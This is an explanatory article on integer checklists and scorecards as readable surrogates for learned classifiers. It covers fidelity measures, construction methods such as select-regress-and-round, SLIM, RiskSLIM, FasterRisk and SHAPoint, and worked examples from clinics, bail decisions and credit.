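# Integer checklists as readable stand-ins for learned classifiers

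## What are an integer checklist, a surrogate and fidelity?

An integer checklist is a short list of yes/no items, each worth a small whole number of points. The user adds up the points for the items that apply and compares the total with a threshold. Hospitals use such lists to sort patients by risk, and lenders use them to decide on credit, under names such as scorecard, scoring system and risk score. Learned classifiers now make many similar decisions, often in ways people cannot follow. If a checklist came close enough to a classifier, evaluators could read and check the checklist instead. A checklist can be close to a classifier because it predicts real outcomes about as accurately or because it makes the same decisions, and either can be true without the other.

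Take an invented example. A clinic wants to phone the patients who are likely to miss their next appointment, and its receptionist works from this card:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed an appointment in the past year | 3 |
| Booked more than four weeks ahead | 2 |
| Under 26 | 1 |
| First visit to this clinic | 1 |
| **Phone the patient if the total is at least** | **4** |

Ana is 41, missed an appointment last spring, booked six weeks ahead and has been to the clinic before. She gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, so the receptionist phones her. Ben is 22, booked five weeks ahead, has been to the clinic before and has never missed an appointment. He gets 2 + 1 = 3 points, which is too few for a call. Two items apply to each of them, so their totals differ only because the items are worth different points.

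A *classifier* is any rule that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of decisions, here "phone" or "don't phone". The card is a classifier, and so is a neural network trained on a million patient records. The facts that go into the rule are its *features*. Age is a feature with many possible values, and the card uses only a yes/no version of it; turning a measured quantity into such items is *binarising*. The total is the *score*, and the *threshold* is the value the score must reach. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, write the score as

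$$z = \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of items on the list, $x_j$ is 1 if item $j$ applies and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is a whole number, which may be negative. They obtain the $w_j$ from data by a recipe they call select, regress and round.

*Accuracy* is the share of cases on which the decision matches the true outcome. If the card is right about 8 patients in 10, its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy depends on where the clinic sets the threshold. *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose two patients who missed their appointments had scores of 5 and 2, and two who turned up had 3 and 1. The patient who missed has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. A tie would count as half a pair. Chance gives an AUC of 50%,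 and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

### Surrogates and fidelity

Suppose the clinic already has a neural network making these decisions. The network is the *original model*, which papers often call the teacher or the black box. A *surrogate* is a simpler rule fitted to the original model's outputs in order to describe it. A surrogate checklist is therefore fitted to what the network decided about patients, rather than to what the patients did, as an ordinary checklist would be. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict which of two recipes a person will prefer, and fitted logical rules to the networks' predictions instead of to the human answers. The practice goes back at least to *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* by Craven and Shavlik (1995), whose algorithm queried a trained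 network and built a readable decision tree from its outputs.

*Fidelity* is the share of cases on which the surrogate's decision matches the original model's, whether or not either decision is correct. If a checklist and the original network agree on 9 out of 10 patients, fidelity is 90%.

Fidelity can be high even when the surrogate is useless. Say the network flags 10 patients in 100 and the surrogate flags nobody. They agree on 90 patients, so fidelity is 90%. *Balanced fidelity* averages the fidelity on the cases the original model accepts (here 0%) and on the cases it rejects (here 100%), which gives this surrogate 50%. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) needed this correction in *AtomEx*, where they fitted integer scorecards to an image classifier's decisions about one class at a time. In their test for "beagle", the classifier accepted only 64 of some 4,000 images, so a card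 that rejected every image would have had a plain fidelity of about 98%. Balanced fidelity is coarser, though, because each of those 64 images changes it by 0.78 percentage points.

*Rank fidelity* compares scores instead of decisions: how far do the two put cases in the same order? Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measure it with a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties,

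$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_s)(C + D + T_f)}}.$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of cases that both scores put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T_s$ is the number of pairs tied only in the simplified score, and $T_f$ is the number tied only in the full one. Tau is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. If the network ranks four patients a, b, c, d and the card ranks them a, c, b, d, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the card instead gives b and c the same total, tau is 5/√30, or 0.91. Ties are common with checklists because they have few possible totals. The clinic's card has only eight, from 0 to 7.

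All these measures depend on the population of cases used to compute them, called the *evaluation distribution*. A card might match the network on 98% of all patients but only 70% of the borderline ones. Under Fossemò and colleagues' definitions, a *global* explanation must approximate the original model wherever people mean to use it, while a *local* one must do so only near a single case. A checklist meant to stand in for a whole model is a global explanation.

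The table below uses ten invented patients to show how accuracy and fidelity can differ. "Yes" means that the patient missed the appointment or, in the other columns, that the rule predicted a missed appointment.

| Patient | True outcome | Network | Checklist A | Checklist B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | yes |
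| 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Accuracy** | | **60%** | **60%** | **90%** |
| **Fidelity to the network** | | | **100%** | **50%** |

Checklist A makes the same decision as the network for every patient, including the four the network gets wrong. Checklist B is wrong only about patient 3, but it matches the network on only five patients. With yes/no decisions, two rules differ exactly where one is right and the other is wrong, so B loses fidelity each time it avoids one of the network's mistakes. B is a much better predictor than A, but it would give the wrong answer to an auditor who wanted to know how the network treats people like patients 9 and 10. Lumadjeng and colleagues found the same split between accuracy and fidelity in real loan data.

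### Three uses of a checklist

The right measure depends on what the checklist is for. It may *replace* the original model, as when a clinic switches off the network and a receptionist adds up points instead. It should then be judged by accuracy or AUC on true outcomes, not by agreement with the old network. Jung and colleagues had a similar kind of replacement in mind, though mostly of unaided human judgement. They wanted rules that judges and doctors could apply in their heads, and their main case was the decision to release or detain defendants before trial.

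If the network stays in use and the checklist is meant to *describe* it to an evaluator, fidelity matters most. In *AtomEx*, the card for "school bus" requires 5 points, and an image earns points when large enough areas of it look like windows, yellow panels, wheels and so on. One photograph of a bus gets 14 points, while an ambulance gets 2 for its wheels. A faithful card should also reproduce the classifier's errors. Of the 64 images that the classifier accepted as beagles, only 43 had that label in the dataset, and the card should accept the other 21 too.

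A checklist can also serve as a *benchmark* for a model that nobody plans to replace or describe. If four items reach 84% accuracy and the network reaches 85%, the network's extra complexity adds one point. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives a good example. Forty-three loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 74% correctly. Linear models that other researchers fitted for the same task got about 78% right. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, or 80%. Two points is about one firm here, so I would not call the ratio better than the fitted models. But extra complexity is not justified in a model that cannot clearly beat one ratio.

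### Unit weights and models of judges

The idea that crude weights may be enough dates back to at least 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable yes/no items and used the total to predict success on parole. The best-known defence of the idea is Dawes's article. Dawes calls a linear model *proper* if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and *improper* if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, chance, or a decision to weight everything equally. Equal weighting is also called *unit weighting*.

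His first example concerns graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated some years after admission. A proper model using test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated .38 with those ratings on new cases (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). Weighting the same three variables equally raised the correlation to .48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's, although that comparison covers only 23 of the 111 students. Another of his rules predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. In one sample of 42 couples, it correctly classified all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones.

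Integer checklists can work because the exact weights matter little once the variables and their directions are right. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which variables to look at and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. Fitted weights are also unstable in small samples, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights. For a checklist to work, the variables need a common scale before they are added, and each should shift the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others.

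An integer checklist falls between equal weights and fitted ones. Lumadjeng and colleagues illustrate this with a credit applicant and three warning signs: high use of available credit, short employment and young age. Their scorecard gives these 5, 3 and 1 points and flags anyone with at least 6. Their *tally* counts each sign as 1 and flags anyone with at least 2. An applicant with the first two signs gets 8 points and a count of 2, so both rules flag them. A young applicant with short employment and low credit use gets a count of 2 but only 4 points, so only the tally flags them.

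Psychologists were also fitting linear models to people's decisions long before anyone fitted surrogates to neural networks. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, proposed using them to analyse what was on a corn judge's mind. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) traces much of the later work, known as "policy capturing", to Hammond's studies of how clinicians use information. The procedure is the same as for a surrogate, except that the original model is a person. Researchers collect the person's decisions on many cases and regress them on the facts the person saw.

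These models were slightly more accurate than the people they copied. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each used the 11 scores of a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The typical clinician's judgements correlated .28 with the actual diagnoses, while the typical linear model of a clinician correlated .31. Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, while a formula always gives the same answer to the same case. His data support this. When he averaged the judgements of all 29 clinicians, which cancels much of this inconsistency, the average correlated .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .33 for a linear model of that average.

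Dawes was less impressed by what the models had captured. On the same patients, random weights with only their directions fixed in advance did about as well (.30) as the weights taken from the clinicians, and equal weights did better (.34). A regression fitted to the diagnoses reached .46. A surrogate can outperform its original only by disagreeing with it on some cases, so its fidelity must be below 100%. Unlike a tired or distracted clinician, a trained classifier usually gives the same output for the same input, so a checklist fitted to one has no such inconsistency to filter out.

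Hoffman (1960), who advocated modeling judges' decisions, argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* that a model that predicts those decisions does not show how the judge thinks. One of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine facts about each, and a weighted sum of the nine correlated .948 with the ratings. Hoffman's argument would apply even if the prediction were perfect. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's decisions perfectly. For positive X and Y, √(X² + Y² + 2XY) does too, because the two are always equal. We cannot tell from the decisions alone which calculation the judge carried out, if either. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share the formula CaCO₃ but differ in crystal structure.

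Hoffman also reported a contrary case, a psychologist he calls D, who said he judged sociability by looking for patterns, with some test scores counting only in pairs and only when both were extreme. A model Hoffman built from this description correlated .88 with D's judgements, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. Hoffman suggests that D's method may have been simpler than D believed, but he warns against generalising from one person. A good linear fit also does not prove that a clinician simply adds up weighted scores. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reanalysed the clinicians' data that Goldberg had used. Models that also took account of how widely the scores within a patient's profile were scattered fitted the clinicians' judgements better than the linear one.

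## How is a checklist built from data, and from a model's decisions?

A builder who wants a short checklist usually starts from a longer statistical model, drops most of its features and rounds the remaining weights. Jung and colleagues made this a fixed procedure called select-regress-and-round. The builder supplies a table of past cases, with their features and true outcomes, and sets two limits in advance: $k$, the largest number of features the checklist may use, and $M$, the largest magnitude of any point value. To binarise measured quantities, Jung and colleagues suggest three bins of roughly equal size, unless the field already has better cut-off points.

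The *select* step adds features one at a time. It tries each feature on its own, keeps the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), then looks for the best feature to add to that one, and stops when it has $k$. The AIC is

$$\text{AIC} = 2p - 2\ln L,$$

where $p$ is the number of fitted coefficients and $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the outcomes that actually occurred. A lower AIC means a better fit after a charge for size. This *forward stepwise selection* is fast because it skips most combinations of features. It also never removes a feature, so an early choice stays even when two later ones make it redundant.

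The *regress* step fits a logistic regression to the chosen features. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability $p$ of the outcome, through $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$. Jung and colleagues use the *lasso* version, which picks the coefficients that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln L + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

The second term penalizes large coefficients. It shrinks all of them and sets some weak ones to exactly zero. $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty. Jung and colleagues try 1,000 values of $\lambda$ and keep the one that predicts best on cases left out of the fit.

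The *round* step rescales the coefficients so that the largest has size $M$, then takes the nearest whole numbers:

$$w_j = \text{round}\!\left(\frac{M\beta_j}{\max_i |\beta_i|}\right).$$

Suppose the clinic's regression on missed appointments gives the coefficients below. The largest is 1.50, so with $M = 3$ the formula doubles every coefficient before rounding.

| Item | Coefficient | Doubled | Points, M = 3 | Points, M = 1 | Points, M = 10 |
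|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed an appointment in the past year | 1.50 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Booked more than four weeks ahead | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Under 26 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| First visit to this clinic | 0.40 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Appointment on a Monday | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With $M = 3$, the result is the receptionist's card. The Monday item has dropped out because 0.4 rounds to zero. Rounding removes any item whose coefficient is less than $1/(2M)$ of the largest, which is a sixth when $M$ is 3. The lasso can remove items too, so the finished list may have fewer than $k$ features.

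The threshold can also come from the regression. If $\beta_0$ is −2.0, the estimated risk passes 50% when the coefficients of the items that apply add up to more than 2.0, or 4 on the doubled scale. Because of rounding, a few cases reach the threshold with an estimated risk below 50%. For example, a 22-year-old with a first visit on a Tuesday, booked five weeks ahead, gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points and a phone call, although the estimated risk is 47.5%.

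Jung and colleagues advise building cards for several small values of $k$ and $M$ and comparing them. No formula gives the right values, because that would require deciding how much accuracy each extra item must add to justify including it.

### The bail rule

An American judge can either release a defendant before trial without payment or set bail, and many defendants who cannot pay stay in jail. Jung and colleagues built a rule for this decision that estimates the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date. They had records of 165,000 non-violent cases with 64 features each. They built rules from a third of the cases, using only the defendants in that third whom judges had released without bail.

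The automatic recipe with five features and $M = 3$ selected age, past failures to appear in court, type of charge, unstable housing and type of defence attorney. Unstable housing added 3 points to a defendant's score, as many as two missed court dates, and one type of attorney subtracted 3. Jung and colleagues thought such items might be unacceptable in court because they could penalise people for being poor. After discussions with the prosecutor's office, they kept only age and past failures to appear, so people did much of the feature selection.

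They then fitted a logistic regression with seven age bands and four bands for the number of past failures. Defendants aged 51 or over and defendants with no past failures were the baselines, which is why both get 0 points. After rescaling and rounding with $M = 3$, several neighbouring bands had the same points and could be merged:

| Age | Points | Past failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
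| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

The rule recommends release for a defendant whose total is below 3.5. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, so the rule recommends bail. A 35-year-old with the same history gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, so it recommends release. To turn a total into a probability, Jung and colleagues looked up what share of released defendants with that total had failed to appear. For a total of 3, the share was 20%.

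The preprint, *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017), gives a different version of the rule, in which $M$ is 10, the age bands are finer and the threshold is 10.5. The two versions disagree about some people. A 28-year-old with one missed date gets 4 + 6 = 10 points under the older rule, which means release, but 2 + 2 = 4 under the newer one, which means bail. At its threshold, the older rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with 79% for the newer one.

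Both versions of the checklist are about as accurate as far more complex models at predicting whether defendants will appear in court. Neither is a surrogate for such a model, because Jung and colleagues fitted the points to what released defendants did, not to a model's predictions. They also trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the same outcomes, but used it only for comparison.

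### Searching whole-number weights directly

In select-regress-and-round, the regression doesn't account for the later rounding. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly a cruder version, which rounds without rescaling, can distort a model. Suppose a lasso gives the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Plain rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which drops half the items and gives the first the same weight as the third. Rescaling to $M = 5$ before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which is much closer to the original proportions. But other multipliers might do better, and the lasso has already distorted the coefficients by shrinking them.

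The alternative is to search among whole-number cards from the start. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, do this with a method called SLIM. Code each outcome $y_i$ as +1 or −1, and let $w$ hold the points plus a constant that does the job of the threshold. SLIM looks for the card that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_i\, w^\top x_i \le 0\right] + C_0 \lVert w \rVert_0 + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

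with every entry of $w$ restricted to a set such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. The first term is the share of cases the card gets wrong. The second multiplies the number of items by a charge $C_0$, so if $C_0$ is 0.01, an item has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. The third is so small that it only breaks ties. Two items worth 2 points each can make the same decisions as two items worth 1 point each, and this term makes SLIM choose the smaller numbers.

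Trying every card is impractical because ten possible items with points from −5 to 5 allow about 26 billion combinations. SLIM uses an integer-programming solver, which splits the possible cards into groups, such as those that use the age item and those that don't. For each group, the solver calculates a limit on how good its best card could be. If that limit is worse than a card already found, the solver discards the whole group without checking its cards. Once it has ruled out all the other cards, the one that remains is provably the best for those cases.

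A builder can also add hard requirements, such as a maximum false-alarm rate or a rule that one item may appear only if another does. With select-regress-and-round, the builder would have to make many cards and hope that one met them.

The drawback is that SLIM's search is slow. Jung and colleagues allowed it up to six hours per model on 21 public datasets, and it finished on only seven. SLIM's cards and those made by Jung and colleagues' method both averaged 86% accuracy, and the results were nearly identical even on the seven datasets where SLIM finished. For ordinary prediction, then, the exact search added little beyond the proof and the hard requirements.

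SLIM counts errors at one threshold, so its totals needn't put cases in a sensible order or correspond to probabilities. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, address this with RiskSLIM, which replaces the error count with the *logistic loss*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}\right) + C_0 \lVert w \rVert_0.$$

The logistic loss, which logistic regression minimises, penalises a confident mistake more than a less confident one, so it rewards accurate probabilities at every total.

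The new loss is curved, which makes the solver's job harder. RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat pieces called *cutting planes*. Each one touches the curve at one candidate card and lies below it everywhere else. Minimising over the flat pieces gives a lower bound on the optimal value, and the best card found so far gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds shrinks as the solver adds pieces. If it reaches zero, that card is certified as optimal.

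A standard cutting-plane method stalled on a synthetic problem with 20 features and 50,000 cases, and its best card after six hours was poor. Ustun and Rudin's version, which interleaves the cutting planes with the splitting into groups, found a good card in 9 minutes and the best one in just under four hours. When a card performs badly, the certificate shows that the limits on items and points are too tight for that data and that more searching would not help.

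FasterRisk omits the certificate to run faster. Its first stage is a *beam search*. It fits every one-item model, keeps the ten best, tries adding every other item to each, keeps the ten best two-item models, and so on up to the size limit. Ordinary stepwise selection keeps only one model at each size, so it can't recover from a bad early choice. The beam search also uses no lasso penalty, so it doesn't shrink the coefficients the way the lasso does.

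The second stage builds a pool of alternatives by swapping one item at a time for another and keeping each swap that raises the loss by no more than a set tolerance, usually 30%. In the third stage, FasterRisk multiplies each model's coefficients by about 20 constants, rounds each version and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It rounds the coefficients one at a time, so a later one can offset the rounding error in an earlier one. For example, if two items nearly always apply together and have coefficients of 1.4 each, ordinary rounding gives 1 + 1 = 2 instead of 2.8, while rounding one at a time can give 1 + 2 = 3.

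On one set of criminal-justice records, RiskSLIM reached a 15-minute time limit whenever the card had more than two items, whereas FasterRisk typically finishes within minutes. The pool also offers a choice between cards that perform about equally well. For predicting whether a breast lesion is malignant, Liu and colleagues show two five-item cards with nearly the same AUC on new patients (85.3% and 85.9%). One has an item for an oval shape, and the other has an extra age item in its place.

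Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, build the score from one-question rules such as "is the patient over 60?". Each new rule corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones, and rules with the same cut-off merge into one line. On four classification tasks, the scores averaged 17 lines, against 41 for AutoScore, a widely used regression-based tool. The points are decimals, such as 1.1 for smoking, so an integer checklist would still need rounding. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) changes the goal to net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a given threshold.

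### Changing the target

All of these methods learn from a column of true outcomes. To make a surrogate, the builder replaces that column with the original model's decisions on the same cases and keeps the rest of the procedure the same. Machine-learning researchers call this *distillation* or *copying*.

The earlier table of ten patients shows how replacing the true outcomes with the network's decisions can change which checklist SLIM chooses. Suppose SLIM must choose between checklists A and B, which have the same number of items. Against the true outcomes, A makes four errors and B makes one, so SLIM chooses B. Against the network's decisions, A makes no errors and B makes five, so SLIM chooses A.

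When SLIM is fitted to the original model's decisions, the first term of its formula is the share of cases on which the card and the model disagree, or 100% minus fidelity. If the builder caps the number of items instead of penalizing each one, a completed search proves that no card within the limits has higher fidelity on the fitting cases than the one it finds. Waiting for the search to finish would be worthwhile for an evaluator who wants to know whether a poor match comes from the method or from the checklist format.

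Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, work out how copying differs from ordinary learning. They write $f_O$ for the original model and $f_C$ for the copy, and define the *fidelity error* as

$$R^{F} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_Z}\left[\ell\big(f_C(z), f_O(z)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ measures the disagreement on one case and $P_Z$ is the distribution that supplies the cases. True outcomes don't appear in it at all. They are also noisy, since two patients with identical records may behave differently, whereas a trained classifier is consistent and will label as many new cases as the builder cares to submit. Unceta and colleagues conclude that a flexible enough copy could in theory reach zero error. A five-item checklist is nowhere near flexible enough. If it still disagrees with the original after a thorough fit to plenty of cases, the limits on the card are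 to blame, not bad luck or a shortage of data.

Copying a model's decisions also avoids a problem in the bail data. Jung and colleagues could fit their rule only to released defendants, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. A model's decision is available for every defendant, jailed or not. The records also contained the judges' decisions, and fitting a card to those would have been policy capturing, with the judges as the original model.

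### Decisions or scores as targets

Most classifiers calculate a score before they make a decision, and either can be the target. A decision on its own is a *hard label*. It treats a patient whom the network rates at 51% exactly like one it rates at 99%, so it hides which cases were close. Scores keep that information. Logistic regression can use them with a small change to its loss:

$$-\sum_i \left[s_i \ln p_i + (1 - s_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\right],$$

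where $s_i$ is the original model's score for case $i$, between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is the surrogate's probability. Software that accepts only yes/no labels can do the same job if it allows weights. The builder enters a patient with a score of 0.7 twice, once as a "yes" with weight 0.7 and once as a "no" with weight 0.3.

With the same trick in SLIM, the two copies of a patient at 0.51 would nearly cancel, so the card's decision for that patient would barely affect the search. That suits the goal of avoiding large disagreements, but plain fidelity counts a disagreement at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99. Scores are the natural target for rank fidelity. To match decisions, a builder can fit the points to the scores and then choose the threshold that matches the most decisions on a separate set of cases.

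Training on scores instead of hard labels helps most when there are few cases. In a test with two overlapping groups of points, *Sample Efficient Learning of Image-Based Diagnostic Classifiers Using Probabilistic Labels* (2021) found that true probabilities gave more accurate classifiers than hard labels when the training set was small, and that the advantage faded as the set grew. Wrong probabilities used alone did worse than hard labels. That test measured accuracy, but a surrogate should describe the original model, including any overconfidence, so an overconfident model's scores are still the right target.

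Some models return only a decision. Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, recover something like a score by asking how far a case would have to move before the decision changed. Their target is

$$\ell(s) = f_O(s)\cdot \xi(s),$$

where $f_O(s)$ is +1 or −1 and $\xi(s)$ is the distance from case $s$ to the nearest case with the opposite decision. With small and medium numbers of cases, copies trained on these distances generally had lower fidelity error than copies trained on hard labels. Finding the distances takes many queries, though. Their more precise method would make about a million calls to the original model for 1,000 cases, if it ran 10 rounds of search with 100 trial points each.

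Jiménez and Pujol trained neural networks and boosted trees on measured quantities, so their gains may not carry over to checklists. With yes/no features, the corresponding distance would be the number of answers that must change to flip the decision.

### Where the cases come from

The simplest way to get cases is to reuse the original model's training data, replacing the outcomes with the model's decisions. But a large network may have almost memorised its training cases, so that its decisions on them nearly match the true outcomes. A checklist fitted to those decisions would then be close to one fitted to the outcomes, and it would miss the errors the network makes on new people. Real cases from outside the training set are safer, and their outcomes don't need to be known.

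If no real cases are available, the builder can invent some. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018) describes drawing random cases from a distribution over the features, labeling them with the original model, and then training the copy on the result. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) treats the choice of invented cases as a separate problem and labels them with hard decisions.

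A card with four yes/no items has only 16 possible sets of answers, but the network may need 200 features to classify a patient, so each invented case must be a full record. If the builder fills in the other features at random, many of the patients will be impossible, such as a 19-year-old who has been coming to the clinic for 30 years. The builder may then use the card's few points to match the network's decisions about these impossible patients.

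Unceta and colleagues point out that using only cases that resemble the training data also has a drawback. The copy should match the original where people are common, but it may behave quite differently near the decision boundary if few people fall there. An evaluator who cares about rare or borderline cases should therefore add more of them and report fidelity on them separately. For a general description of the model in use, the cases should resemble the people it is applied to.

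### When almost every decision is the same

When the original model accepts very few cases, a method that minimizes only the number of disagreements may produce a checklist that rejects every case. The usual remedy is to give the accepted and rejected cases equal total weight. If the model accepts 20 cases in 1,000, each accepted case then counts 980/20 = 49 times as much as each rejected one, and the weighted error is 100% minus balanced fidelity.

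SLIM offers a second remedy, which Ustun and Rudin designed for rare diseases. The builder sets a maximum error rate on one group, and the solver minimizes the error rate on the other. For example, an evaluator could require a card to match at least 95% of the network's rejections and, within that limit, as many of its acceptances as possible.

Tredowicz and colleagues faced this imbalance when they fitted integer cards to an image classifier's hard decisions. For each class, such as "school bus", they took that class's training images plus about 10,000 images drawn evenly from all 1,000 classes, which gave them far more acceptances than a random sample would. A flexible surrogate first learned to divide images into recurring parts. They then froze those parts and replaced the surrogate with the card.

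For each set of cut-offs on the areas of these parts, the points come from a logistic regression that weights the two decisions equally and allows no negative points. The program adjusts the cut-offs one at a time, rounds the points, and uses a separate set of images to choose the total required for acceptance. Equal weighting and rounding both shift the totals, so the regression's own threshold may no longer be a good one. Fidelity is measured on a third set of images, used in neither step.

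### SHAPoint: points from a model's attributions

A checklist can also draw on a model without copying its decisions. Meirman, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPoint*, start with a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They train it on true outcomes in the usual way and then calculate its SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features:

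$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for a person, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, and $\phi_j(x)$ is the part credited to feature $j$. If a patient's blood pressure has a SHAP value of 0.8, it raised that patient's output by 0.8.

SHAPoint ranks the features by the average size of their SHAP values and keeps the top few. It can also add columns of random numbers to the data and stop selecting features when it reaches one of these columns in the ranking. For each selected feature, it grows a small decision tree that predicts the feature's SHAP value from the feature alone. The branches of this tree become the bands on the card, so the cut points come from the model's behaviour. The lowest band of each feature gets 0 points, and the program scales the others to a common range and converts them to whole numbers.

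Meirman and colleagues tried this on 70,000 patient records with 11 features, where the task was to identify cardiovascular disease. With three features and at most four bands each, they got this card:

| Systolic blood pressure | Points | Age | Points | Cholesterol | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 118.5 | 0 | Up to 42.5 | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| 118.5 to 129.5 | 2 | 42.5 to 54.4 | 3 | Above normal | 1 |
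| 129.5 to 134.5 | 5 | 54.4 to 60.8 | 4 | Well above normal | 4 |
| Over 134.5 | 10 | Over 60.8 | 6 | | |

A 57-year-old with a systolic pressure of 132 and above-normal cholesterol gets 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 points out of 20.

The procedure fits the model's attributions one feature at a time. It never adjusts the points to bring the card's total closer to the model's output. The two can differ because the card leaves out eight features, rounds the rest, and doesn't capture interactions between features. Suppose being over 60 adds 0.2 to the model's output for non-smokers and 1.0 for smokers, and half the patients over 60 smoke. A tree that uses only age would give all of these patients the average, 0.6, which is too high for the non-smokers and too low for the smokers. Meirman and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be less faithful when features interact strongly.

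Meirman and colleagues nevertheless write that the method "ensures high fidelity to the underlying XGBoost predictions" (XGBoost is the boosted-tree software they used). The evidence they report is about predicting disease. On the test patients, the card's AUC was 78.4%, compared with 79.9% for the tree model. That small loss for such a simple card supports using it as a replacement, but it doesn't measure how closely the card's predictions match the tree model's. Both scores were available for the 14,000 test patients, so they could have measured fidelity without new data by calculating Kendall's tau between the scores, or by setting a threshold for each and counting how often the decisions matched.

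## How close do these checklists come to a random forest?

How close the checklists come depends on the data. In the bail study by Jung and colleagues, a rule that used two features did almost exactly as well as a random forest that used 64. On the 21 public datasets they also tested, rules with up to five features had a mean AUC of 87%, while the forests had 92%.

A random forest, here with 1,000 trees, is harder to match than logistic regression because its trees can capture interactions between features, which a weighted sum can't.

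### The 21 datasets

The datasets come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learning methods. Jung and colleagues chose datasets that posed a yes/no question, came in a standard and complete form, and had more than ten features after binarising. They also required that a person could plausibly learn to solve the problem from those features. This last requirement allowed tasks such as telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones but excluded images described pixel by pixel. The results therefore apply to tables of meaningful facts and may not carry over to images or text. The datasets range in size from 178 wines to 41,188 clients whom a Portuguese bank phoned to sell a deposit account.

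Jung and colleagues measured AUC by *tenfold cross-validation*. They split each dataset into ten parts, built a model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test, so no model was tested on cases used to build it.

The comparison gave the complex models an advantage. They could use every feature, 20 on average, and they had numeric features both as raw numbers and in bins, whereas the checklists had only the bins. On the other hand, a "five-feature" checklist can be fairly long, because Jung and colleagues counted a feature once no matter how many items it became. Their checklist for a set of German credit records uses five features but has 13 non-zero point values.

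With points from −3 to 3, the five-feature rules did as well as logistic regression on all the features, with or without the lasso penalty, both on average and on almost every individual dataset. Random forests did better on many of the datasets. The rules' AUC of 87% means that they put 13 of every 100 positive–negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8 for the forests, whose AUC was 92%. Jung and colleagues call this gap smaller than one might have expected, but the rules made about 60% more ordering mistakes than the forests.

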